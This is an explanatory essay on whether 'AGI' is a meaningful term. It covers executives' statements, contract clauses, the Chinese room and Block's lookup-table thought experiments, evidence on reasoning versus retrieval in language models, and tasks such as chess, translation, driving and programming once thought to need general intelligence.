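OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has repeatedly criticised the term "AGI". In December 2024 he said that it becomes less useful as we approach AGI, Windows Central reported. A month later he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. By June 2025 he thought the definition of AGI mostly "doesn't matter", because even the same person often defines it in different ways, according to AI Magazine's *The Future of AI* (2025). He cared more about the steady rate of progress than about whether someone declared "AGI victory" in 2026 or 2028. Newsio reported that when CNBC asked him that August whether GPT-5 brought AGI any closer, he said AGI was "not a super useful term" because companies used several definitions.

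Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, accused Altman of making this complaint to avoid regulation. He told Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, that it was like a cocaine salesman saying it's unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. Altman's complaint could be true even if Tegmark is right about the motive.

A year later, executives were calling the term AGI meaningless and also saying that AGI had arrived. On an earnings call on 26 August 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said, "For many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI," but called such milestones "kind of senseless", according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Earnings*. PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says AI Is Already Productive, Not Just Promising* reported that he thought the real test was whether AI does useful work and makes a profit. A few days before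 Astra's launch, Altman reportedly called AGI at best "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

At the launch on 3 September, Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He also described AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) took this as confirmation that AGI had become a marketing term.

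Some of the trouble comes from people using "AGI" in different senses, which they can fix by saying which one they mean. In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman did this when he asked Huang how soon AI could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think it's now," Huang replied, pointing out that Fridman had not said the company had to last. But he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero, as Jacobs (2026) reported in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*. Because both standards were definite, Huang could judge that current systems met the first but not the second, which was harder.

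His later remarks are less helpful. The phrase AGI "for many tasks" leaves out generality, because a large enough collection of narrow programs is also good at many tasks. Useful work and profit can't replace the notion of strong AI either, because spreadsheets have provided both for decades.

The other difficulty is that AGI, like adulthood, has no sharp boundary, though that need not make the notion useless. In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compared the approach to AGI with driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. Someone leaving New York can plan most of the route without a more exact address. Near the end the driver needs one, because San Jose and Napa are on different roads, and passengers with different destinations will disagree about whether they have arrived. Even then, "the Bay Area" is still a meaningful term that excludes places such as Ohio.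 Altman's remark that the term AGI is getting less useful is reasonable if he meant that people now need to name particular abilities.

However, the abilities that people associate with AGI may not be as close together as the places in the Bay Area. According to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on a test of very hard mathematics but 41.4% on a test of automating workflows. Brockman had described the models of a few months earlier as "very jagged", superhuman at many tasks but still struggling with some basic ones. If some of these abilities arrive many years before others, using a single name for them could mislead people even when AGI is far off.

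### What still depends on the notion?

The notion of strong AI has complicated a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. Their agreement originally allowed OpenAI's nonprofit board to restrict Microsoft's access to future technology by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI. Goldman wrote that Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and reportedly wanted to remove the clause. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced new terms that would require an independent panel of experts to verify any such declaration. If the panel verified one, the companies' revenue-sharing arrangement would end, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.

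Suppose that OpenAI owed Microsoft $10 billion for each year's revenue and declared AGI at the start of 2028. Microsoft would earn another $30 billion by the end of 2030 if the expert panel disagreed, but nothing for those three years if it agreed. The panel would need a definition of AGI, and there was more than one candidate. The definition in OpenAI's charter is based on economically valuable work, while the companies' 2023 contract reportedly referred to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. A narrow system that designed very successful drugs might meet the profit standard without being general, and a general system might fail it if competitors sold similar systems cheaply.

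In April 2026 the companies removed this problem by agreeing that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap (Microsoft, 2026). In the example, Microsoft would get its $30 billion whether or not anyone had built AGI, unless the payments reached the cap first. When Brockman welcomed "the AGI era" four months later, he noted that the term no longer had any contractual effect. Business Standard pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* that OpenAI did not make the claim formally in its launch materials. Under the earlier terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel.

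The change is good evidence that AGI is a bad trigger for payments, especially when one side gains by declaring that it has been reached and people disagree about how to check. But it is weak evidence that the notion is empty, since a builder and a client might agree to replace "payment is due when the house is comfortable" with a date even though some houses are more comfortable than others.

Amazon also considered tying money to AGI. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* reported that, as of February 2026, $35 billion of the planned investment depended on either an AGI milestone or a stock market listing, though the terms were still under negotiation. Lee (2026) reported in *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* that Amazon had completed the full $50 billion investment by early August. OpenAI had confirmed in June that it had confidentially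 filed for a listing, so the payment may not have required anyone to decide whether AGI existed.

Some commitments that refer to AGI are harder to replace with a date. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical condition for doing so. Nobody can keep such a promise, or accuse OpenAI of breaking it, without some idea of what AGI is.

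A law can regulate AI according to its generality without referring to human-level ability. The European Union's AI Act places special duties on companies that provide "general-purpose" models, meaning models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that only reads X-rays is not general-purpose, even with a chat window in front of it, though other parts of the law may apply to it. The law also presumes that a general-purpose model has especially far-reaching capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Counting operations is easier than measuring capabilities directly, but it is only a rough substitute.

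Forecasts also depend on the notion of strong AI, and on how the forecaster defines it. Some researchers count a system as AGI if it can reliably do any mental task that a competent human can, while others require it to match the best experts at everything. Suppose two forecasters both expect machines to meet the first standard in 2028 and the second in 2035. One may still predict AGI seven years before the other, because they define it differently. A student deciding whether to train as a doctor would learn more by asking when AI will be able to diagnose most patients, and when it will be able to run a clinic without doctors, than by asking when AGI will arrive.

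## Could a system converse perfectly by looking things up?

A student who has memorised the answers to an exam will get the same mark as one who understands the subject, if the questions don't change. Strong AI might differ from a narrow tool in a similar way, by working out answers that the tool only looks up. Two thought experiments describe machines that converse perfectly without understanding what is said. Nobody has built either machine, but the thought experiments help show what to look for in real language models.

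### Searle's Chinese room

Searle casts himself as the person who answers Chinese questions by following rules:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing, which looks to him like squiggles.
2. People outside pass in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch by their shapes.
3. They pass in a third batch, with more rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to send back.
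4. Searle doesn't know it, but the first batch contains background knowledge about restaurants, the second is a story about a hamburger, and the third is a list of questions about the story. The symbols he sends back are the answers.
5. He gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

Searle still has no idea that the story is about a hamburger. He has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, so he concludes that the computer wouldn't understand the story either. He could follow the rules of any program, even one that simulated a Chinese speaker's brain cell by cell, so he thinks running a program is never enough for understanding. He accepts that machines can think, since he regards the brain as one. In his view, the brain's biology produces understanding, and a program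 copies only the pattern of the brain's activity.

The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the whole system understands Chinese even though Searle doesn't. Searle is only one part of that system, which also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger meant.

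This answer assumes that if anything in Searle's head understood Chinese, Searle would too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the philosophers David Cole and Ned Block think the result would be more like two people in one head. Cole points out that someone could ask, in Chinese, how tall the speaker was or what they had eaten for breakfast, and the answers wouldn't be Searle's. If anyone understands the conversation, it is this other character. Searle therefore can't tell from his own experience whether the character understands anything, though that doesn't prove that it does.

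The size of modern programs also makes Searle's intuition harder to trust. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce each word. At one a second, he would take more than 6,000 years to write a word. Few people can reliably judge what a mind that could hold such a program would understand.

Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. Someone who used the room to deal with Chinese customers would care about its lack of understanding only if that eventually made the answers worse.

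### Block's lookup machine

Block defended the systems reply, but in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) he also imagined a machine that he thought plainly lacked intelligence. To build it, a huge team of programmers would list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which at least one side is sensible. To keep that side consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

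The machine is very simple. When the user types a sentence, it finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. When the user replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence from one of them. It could discuss tides or tax law for an hour, because the programmers would have written out all those conversations in advance.

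Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a person who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The games are brilliant, but the person in the middle may know hardly anything about chess.

Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He would still call Martians intelligent if they traded with us and wrote for our journals, even if their minds worked on quite different principles from ours. He wanted to rule out only the lookup method, and he admitted he couldn't say exactly what intelligence requires instead.

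The computer scientist Drew McDermott thought even the comparison with a toaster was too hasty. Programmers sometimes speed up a program by calculating its results in advance and storing them. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) imagines doing this to a program that simulates a human mind, until only a table remains. If the original program had thoughts, he argues, we can't dismiss the possibility that the table has them too. Block could reply that the thinking happened while the program was filling in the table, and that the machine only plays it back, like a recording of Aunt Bertha. The comparison seems fair, although an ordinary recording can't respond to whatever someone says to it.

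### Why nobody could build it

The table would be impossibly large. Suppose people use only 10,000 different words and a conversation lasts for 500. There are 10,000 possibilities for the first word, 10,000 for the second, and so on, which makes

10,000^500 = (10^4)^500 = 10^2000

possible conversations. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Even if each atom could store a whole conversation, the table would fill 10^1920 universes.

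Most of these conversations are gibberish, and the machine needs only one reply to each thing the user might say. Even so, if the user types half of the words and has only ten sensible choices for each, there are 10^250 cases. Other assumptions give larger numbers. Block considers an estimate of 10^1500 for an hour of typing, while McDermott, who lets the user type up to 85 words at a time, gets more than 10^17,000.

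The computer scientist Stuart Shieber asked how long such a machine could last if it used all the storage that physics might allow. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, assumes that each word carries about 5 bits of information, as if the speaker chose it from 32 equally likely words. At 200 words a minute, conversation carries about 16.7 bits a second, so there are about 2^(16.7t) different conversations lasting t seconds. If the machine needs at least one bit of storage for each, then

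longest conversation in seconds = log₂(bits of storage) / 16.7

Doubling the storage adds only 0.06 seconds of conversation. Shieber supposes that every cube of space about 10^−35 metres across could hold one bit, far more than anyone expects to be possible. A machine as large as the universe could then converse for 37 seconds. But signals can't travel faster than light, so most of its memory would be too far away to consult in time, which reduces the limit to about 27 seconds, or 90 words. A machine a mile in radius that stored a trillion bits per cubic centimetre could converse for less than six seconds.

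Block didn't think the size of the table weakened his argument. He was attacking the idea that intelligence simply means the capacity to converse sensibly, and that definition fails if something could conceivably meet it without being intelligent. He speculated that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, where creatures the size of electrons could write out the table.

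The possibility of such a system is a good objection to defining intelligence as the ability to converse, but it matters much less if we treat conversation as evidence of intelligence. Hoofprints are good evidence of a horse even though someone could have made them with a carved stick. No real machine can sustain an hour of unrestricted conversation entirely by looking it up, so a machine that does sustain one must be doing something else.

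A practical system must compress what it knows, and that usually means generalising. McDermott gives the example of a user who says, "My name is Pradeep," and later asks the machine for his name. Block's lookup table needs separate conversations for Pradeep, Michio and every other name. An ordinary program can store whatever name it receives in a labelled slot and copy it out later. This one rule replaces a vast number of entries and also works for names the programmer has never heard of. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought that the task of intelligence was to avoid this sort of explosion in the number of entries. Block replies that anyone who adds this requirement to the definition of intelligence has agreed with him that the inner workings matter.

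Language models are much smaller than the text they are trained on. In 2024 Meta trained the smaller of its first Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion words and pieces of words, or roughly 60 terabytes of text. The finished model takes up about 16 gigabytes, nearly 4,000 times less, so it can't contain all of that text, though it may contain passages that appeared many times. But this compression doesn't guarantee understanding. A student allowed one page of notes in an exam could fill it with the principles of the subject or just the answers to the most common questions.

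### Do language models retrieve or reason?

One way to test whether a system is looking up its answers is to change the rules of a familiar task. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to add two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9 and in which "10" means nine. The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9. They also asked the model which number came after a given one, to check that it was counting in base 9. GPT-4 got almost all the ordinary sums right and did much worse in base 9, though still better than chance.

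In 2024, researchers at Apple added an irrelevant remark to school maths problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Accuracy on such problems fell by up to 65%, and by about 17% for OpenAI's o1-preview.

In 2025 researchers developing the Putnam-AXIOM test changed the variables and constants in problems from a university mathematics competition, so that models couldn't have seen the answers. O1-preview had solved 42% of the original problems but lost almost half of this accuracy on the altered ones. Marcus's *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* reports that in medical tests from the same year, models often stayed accurate after key information was removed, yet minor changes made them unstable.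 A right answer without the necessary information is arguably more worrying than a wrong one, because it suggests that the model was recognising the question.

These models, all now out of date, performed somewhere between a lookup table, which would have failed every altered problem, and a perfect reasoner, which would have done as well as on the original problems. People also make more mistakes in base 9, but someone who understood the rule and had plenty of time would make few. There is now also evidence from problems that had no known answer. When GPT-6 Astra contributed to the result about gaps between primes, it can't have just found the answer in its training data, because nobody had proved the result before.

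Another approach is to trace a model's answers back to its training documents. Laura Ruis and colleagues did this for two models from the company Cohere in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had raised or lowered the probability of a particular answer. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For simple maths problems, the figures were 7% and zero.

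The documents that helped the models most with maths tended to show a method, such as computer code for finding the slope of a line, and the same documents helped when the numbers were different. This suggests that the models had learned how to do the problems. But the documents sampled were only a small part of the models' training data, so some answers might have been in other documents.

Models can also mix remembered pieces with new ones. OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches a model's training data for exact matches with the model's output. When one of the institute's models worked through a competition problem, the tool found one of the calculations word for word in the training data.

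In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for intermediate steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The sentence didn't mention Texas, but they found a pattern of activity that represented Texas and helped produce the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A stored answer to the whole question wouldn't have changed in this way. They also found a more direct connection between Dallas and Austin, so the model seems to have used both an intermediate step and a shortcut.

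The same model added 36 and 59 in two parts. One part estimated a total of around 92, while the other determined that the last digit must be 5, because the two numbers ended in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. The second part is a lookup table, but it needs only 100 entries to cover every pair of last digits, like the sums children learn by heart. The model also used the same table to predict the year in a citation from the journal's volume number. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the 1, as schools teach.

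These experiments are better evidence of reasoning than a correct answer alone, because when the researchers changed a step, the answer changed too. But their methods gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the questions they tried, and those were mostly short. The results also suggest that a system can both retrieve and reason, as a person does when multiplying 47 by 36 on paper, recalling 7 × 6 from memory and working out the rest.

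### The dispute in *Nature*

Most people can't look inside a language model, so they have to judge it by its answers. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that answers are enough to judge by, and that current models already have general intelligence. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they observe that we judge whether other people understand by what they say and the problems they solve, without trying to "peer inside their heads".

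The article sets out three levels of increasingly demanding evidence, according to Johnson, who wrote about it for the University of California. The first is ordinary conversation, the second includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems, and the third is revolutionary discovery, which very few humans achieve. The article argues that models have reached the first two. It doesn't treat false statements as disqualifying, since people have false memories and biases too.

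Part of their evidence is Jones and Bergen's Turing test, in which GPT-4.5 passed for the human 73% of the time. The model was instructed to play a shy young person who used internet slang. Without those instructions, it passed only 36% of the time.

ELIZA, a 1960s program also included in the experiment, won 23% of its games, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-4o. ELIZA looks for key words and ranks them. In Block's example, someone types that their father is afraid of everybody, and ELIZA can ask what else comes to mind when they think of their father. Since a program that works this way won nearly a quarter of its games, the test provides only weak evidence of understanding.

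In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) points out that there is no single Turing test. He borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing" by an expert, who might ask for a sum in base 9. But Chen and colleagues don't rely on five-minute chats, and solving unfamiliar mathematical problems is much harder to fake.

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in *Nature* that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a longer version in Marcus's newsletter, they mention a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons succeeded with pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason about people in general.

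Their main example is a study, which Quattrociocchi also worked on, of how language models and people judge news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people. But when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people frequently lowered their confidence or declined to give a firm judgement. The models still tended to classify the source confidently, even when the researchers had told them that the evidence was uncertain.

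This is a real fault in a system that people use to check the news. But it is a difference in behaviour, which the researchers found by comparing confidence as well as verdicts. The finding shows that matching verdicts are poor evidence of matching judgement, but it doesn't show that behaviour in general is poor evidence. Harder tasks would likewise soon reveal what the pigeons couldn't do. Marcus and his co-authors also cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but productivity gains depend on how firms use AI as well as on what it can do.

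In another letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects that people and language models aren't equally mysterious. We don't fully know how human minds work, so we explain what people do by their intelligence. But Vannacci argues that we know a language model predicts text, and that this already explains its behaviour. However, "it predicts text" doesn't explain why the model answered "Austin" any better than "their neurons fired" explains why a person did. And if a complete account of how a system works left no room for intelligence, people would stop being intelligent once neuroscientists fully explained how the brain works.

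The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, uses the lookup table against Chen and colleagues. He accepts that nobody could build it, but thinks it shows that the right outputs don't amount to intelligence, which is Block's point about definitions. His stronger argument is that when we judge a person by behaviour, we already know that the person has a human brain and grew up among people, and we should take this into account.

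In people, abilities tend to occur together. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can almost certainly also notice that the second page of a client's letter is missing. A model might pass because it has learned from thousands of exam answers, so its mark is weaker evidence that it would notice the missing page. An employer can check by giving both of them the incomplete letter.

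## Which tasks said to need general intelligence have needed it?

Machines have since done several tasks that researchers said would need general intelligence. The assumption was natural, because every person who plays good chess or translates novels also has general intelligence. Checking whether those machines were general or narrow is a way to test it.

### What does "AI-complete" mean?

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined "AI-complete" in the 1980s, by analogy with "NP-complete" in the theory of computing. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all the others. Similarly, a solution to one AI-complete problem is supposed to bring general intelligence with it. Shapiro's encyclopaedia article *Artificial Intelligence* puts natural language in this class. It argues that a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system, because people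 can express nearly all their knowledge in language and understanding language takes encyclopaedic knowledge. Most people use the term more loosely, usually just to convey how hard a problem is, according to LessWrong's *AI-complete*.

Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, proposed an exact definition in 2012. An "AI problem" is any problem that at least some human can solve. A problem C is AI-complete if

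1. C is an AI problem, and
2. an efficient procedure can convert every other AI problem into a case of C.

The Turing test requires general intelligence because the interrogator can ask any question, but chess doesn't because a chess position can't hold enough information. There are roughly 10^44 legal positions, so choosing one conveys about 146 bits (log₂(10^44)), enough for 18 letters of text at 8 bits each.

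Yampolskiy also lists translation as a strong candidate, but the definition doesn't obviously fit it. A translator can translate a question about tax law into French without knowing the answer. Someone could write a story in which the right French word depends on solving a hard puzzle, but translators rarely encounter such stories.

The necessity argument needs a simpler claim than this one, about a task T and a standard S:

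for every system x, if x does T to standard S, then x has general intelligence.

One narrow system that does a task to the specified standard refutes the claim that the task needs general intelligence. A general system that does the task doesn't prove the claim, because a narrow one might do it later. A broad system that does the task while falling well short of the human level overall shows only that the task doesn't need strong AI.

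When a system does a task said to need general intelligence, people can still defend the claim by raising the standard, calling the system "general", or deciding that the task never had much to do with intelligence. Shapiro complains that a task stops counting as AI as soon as a program can do it, so that "AI is left with only its failures". His example is James Slagle's program SAINT, which solved integrals at the level of a first-year calculus student. It was an AI project at the time, but many people no longer think of the better programs sold today as AI. A fair test sets the standard in advance and tries the system on other tasks to check its breadth.

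### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Their program imitated human players by looking for moves that served goals such as protecting the king, but it played badly.

Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* made the more specific guess that programs able to beat anyone at chess would be "programs of general intelligence", which might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry instead. The computer scientist Ernest Davis recalled this guess while thinking about IBM's Deep Blue. He writes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that it had seemed far-fetched even in 1979.

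Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997 by 3½ games to 2½. It chose its moves roughly like this:

1. It listed its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on for about six moves by each side. It looked further ahead when there were captures and checks.
2. It gave each position at the end of these lines a score, using a formula that weighed about 8,000 features, such as the number of pieces and the safety of the king.
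3. It worked backwards, assuming that it would always choose the move with the highest score and that its opponent would choose the one with the lowest.
4. It played the move that came out best.

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking 12 turns ahead means considering 35^12, or about 3.4 × 10^18, positions. Deep Blue used 480 special chips that IBM built to examine positions, and it could examine up to 200 million a second. At that speed, the search would have taken more than 500 years. But once a program has found one reply that ruins a move, it can skip the other replies. In the best case, this reduces the number of positions to about 2 × 35^6, or 3.7 billion, which Deep Blue could examine in 18 seconds.

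Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without general intelligence, which Hofstadter had guessed such a program would need. It was extremely narrow. Davis pointed out that it couldn't answer questions such as whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one, or even what checkmate is.

Davis nevertheless thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper, the ability to step outside a game and think about it. He was writing after Kasparov had won an earlier match, in 1996, by finding and exploiting the machine's weaknesses. Deep Blue couldn't do this, so IBM's engineers studied the defeat, improved the chips and consulted grandmasters before the rematch. The engineers' general intelligence contributed to Deep Blue's victory, but the necessity argument is about what the machine itself needs, and Deep Blue needed very little general intelligence to win at chess.

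Checkers had a similar history. Arthur Samuel's program of the 1950s learned from its own wins and losses, much as people do, but Chinook, which became world champion in 1994, relied on memory and speed. According to *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (Hayes, 2012), Chinook stored the result of all 443,748,401,247 positions with eight or fewer pieces on the board. Such a lookup table can be built for checkers endgames, but not for an hour of conversation, as Block's machine would require.

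### Translation

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and early researcher in machine translation, thought that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) describes a boy called John who has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it. To translate the sentence "The box was in the pen," a translator has to decide whether "pen" means a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could work this out, although any reader with enough English does it without thinking.

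The mathematician Warren Weaver suggested in 1949 that a machine could settle the meaning of a word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers. They can tell what "pen" means because they know that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens, which the story doesn't mention. A program that always chose the writing tool when "inkstand" was nearby would be right about "The pen was in the inkstand" but wrong about "The inkstand was in the pen".

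Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that someone could give the machine the knowledge it lacked. He called this "utterly chimerical", because the machine would need a universal encyclopaedia. Even that wouldn't be enough, since people know endlessly many facts that they have never stored. Someone who knows there are eight chairs in a room also knows there are more than five and fewer than nine, ten or eleven. A machine would have to draw such inferences when a person would, and nobody had seriously proposed a way to make it do so.

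He also warned against being impressed by partial success. If a program settles 16 words of a 20-word Russian sentence but leaves three possible translations for each of the other four, there are still 81 (3^4) versions of the sentence. He recommended that a person correct the machine's draft. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) predicted that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts.

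The first programs to translate well enough for millions of people to use them were narrow. Researchers at IBM developed a statistical method around 1990, using records of the Canadian parliament in English and French. To translate a French sentence f, the program looks for the English sentence e that makes

P(e) × P(f | e)

as large as possible. P(e) is how probable e is as a piece of English, and P(f | e) is how probable the French is as a translation of it. The program estimates both by counting words and phrases in existing texts. Hayes gave Google Translate, which then used this method, the French proverb *Chat échaudé craint l'eau froide*. It produced "A scalded cat fears cold water", for which his old French teacher would have given full marks. A skilled translator might have written "Once burned, twice shy".

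Such a program would probably have translated the sentence as saying that John's toy box was inside a writing pen, because that is what "pen" usually means. Current language models handle the sentence easily. It may have been in their training data, since it is the best-known example in the field, but translating well also requires handling many similar sentences that nobody has discussed.

The annual WMT competition shows who translates best now. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that professional annotators judged translations of whole documents. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used an AI judge to rank the next year's entries. Strong general-purpose systems such as GPT-5.5 were consistently near the top, and small open models were near the bottom. Human translators working from scratch had an average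 rank of 13.3. The best entry, with an average rank of 1.3, came from people who corrected a machine's draft, as Bar-Hillel had recommended.

This doesn't establish that machines now translate better than people. The judge may have preferred the corrected drafts because they were more polished, or because it penalizes the liberties good translators take with sentence structure. The paper leaves that question to human judges. But Bar-Hillel's claim that machines would "never approach" human translators is no longer tenable.

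He was closer to right about what good translation takes. The best systems have something like his universal encyclopaedia, because developers trained them on text about nearly everything. Even Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), whose only aim was to win at translation, started from such models. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, they had language models write a series of improved translations of each passage, then compare them in pairs and vote for a winner. The best translation has so far come from broad systems, but it hasn't needed strong AI, because language models were already translating very well when they still made elementary mistakes in other subjects.

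### Driving

People who think driving needs general intelligence usually point to rare situations. A police officer may wave cars through a red light, or a mattress may fall off a van. A child's ball rolling into the road means a child may follow. Nobody can list all such cases in advance, so according to the necessity argument, handling them requires general intelligence. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla has promised self-driving cars for years, wrote in 2021 that driving in general requires solving "a large part of real-world AI".

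Waymo runs driverless taxis. Each car senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and compares what it detects with a detailed map. Neural networks predict where nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will go, and the software then chooses a path. The car repeats this process many times a second.

By the end of June 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 96 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

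reduction = 1 − (Waymo crashes per million miles / human crashes per million miles)

Waymo's cars had 91% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and 80% fewer that caused any injury. The cars had still not driven far enough for a useful comparison of deaths, since American drivers cause only a little over one death per 100 million miles.

These cars drive only in areas that Waymo has chosen and mapped, and they can request advice from a person over the network. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. The cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they often requested confirmation from a person first. So many requests came in at once that responses were delayed, and some cars stood still and blocked the road. That month, Waymo also recalled its software because cars in Austin had driven past school buses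 that had stopped for children.

Waymo's driving system is narrow, as it can't do anything except drive. But Waymo has added a component trained with Gemini, Google's general model, to interpret unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the component can recommend turning round even if there is room to drive past. Knowing that fires are dangerous isn't specific to driving, so Waymo's engineers have drawn on a general model for the cases where narrow systems are weakest.

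Whether driving needs general intelligence depends on the standard. A narrow system, with occasional human help, can drive around a mapped city with far fewer injuries than human drivers cause. But no system has yet shown that it can drive alone wherever a competent person could, including on an unmapped mountain road in snow.

### Programming contests

Yampolskiy argued in 2012 that programming was at least as hard as any AI-complete problem. If a machine could write any program described in ordinary language, one could ask it for a program that would answer a given remark as an average person would. With enough such programs, the machine could pass the Turing test. Even simple programming assignments involve common sense. A student asked to write a tic-tac-toe program knows without being told that the program shouldn't take an hour to move.

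Programming contests are difficult but more limited, because the problems state all the requirements, including how fast the program must run, and a computer marks the answers by running them on hidden tests. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode, a language model trained specifically to write code, reached about the level of the median competitor. It generated up to a million programs for each problem, discarded those that failed the example tests, and submitted a few of the rest.

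OpenAI made a more direct comparison in its 2025 paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. Its model o1 was a general language model trained to reason at length before answering. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, OpenAI trained a version called o1-ioi further on programming and added a strategy that people had designed:

1. Split each problem into the parts for which the judges award points.
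2. Generate 10,000 programs for each part.
3. Generate test inputs, run the programs on them, and group together the programs that give the same outputs.
4. Rank the groups and submit programs from the best ones, up to the limit of 50 submissions per problem.

The system scored 213 points out of 600, which put it near the middle of the human competitors. When OpenAI relaxed the rules to allow 10,000 submissions, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

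The later model o3 scored 396 within the ordinary limit, without the hand-built strategy. OpenAI generated about 1,000 programs for each problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. On harder problems, o3 had learned to check its work by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its outputs with those of the fast one. On the contest site Codeforces, o1-ioi with its full strategy had a rating of 2214, ahead of 98% of competitors, and o3 had a rating of 2724, ahead of 99.8%.

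o3 beat the more specialised o1-ioi, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of generality, because o1-ioi was also built on a general language model and o3 had received more training. The experiment does show that a model can learn for itself a strategy that engineers would otherwise have to design. In September 2025, OpenAI's general models solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest, which no human team did.

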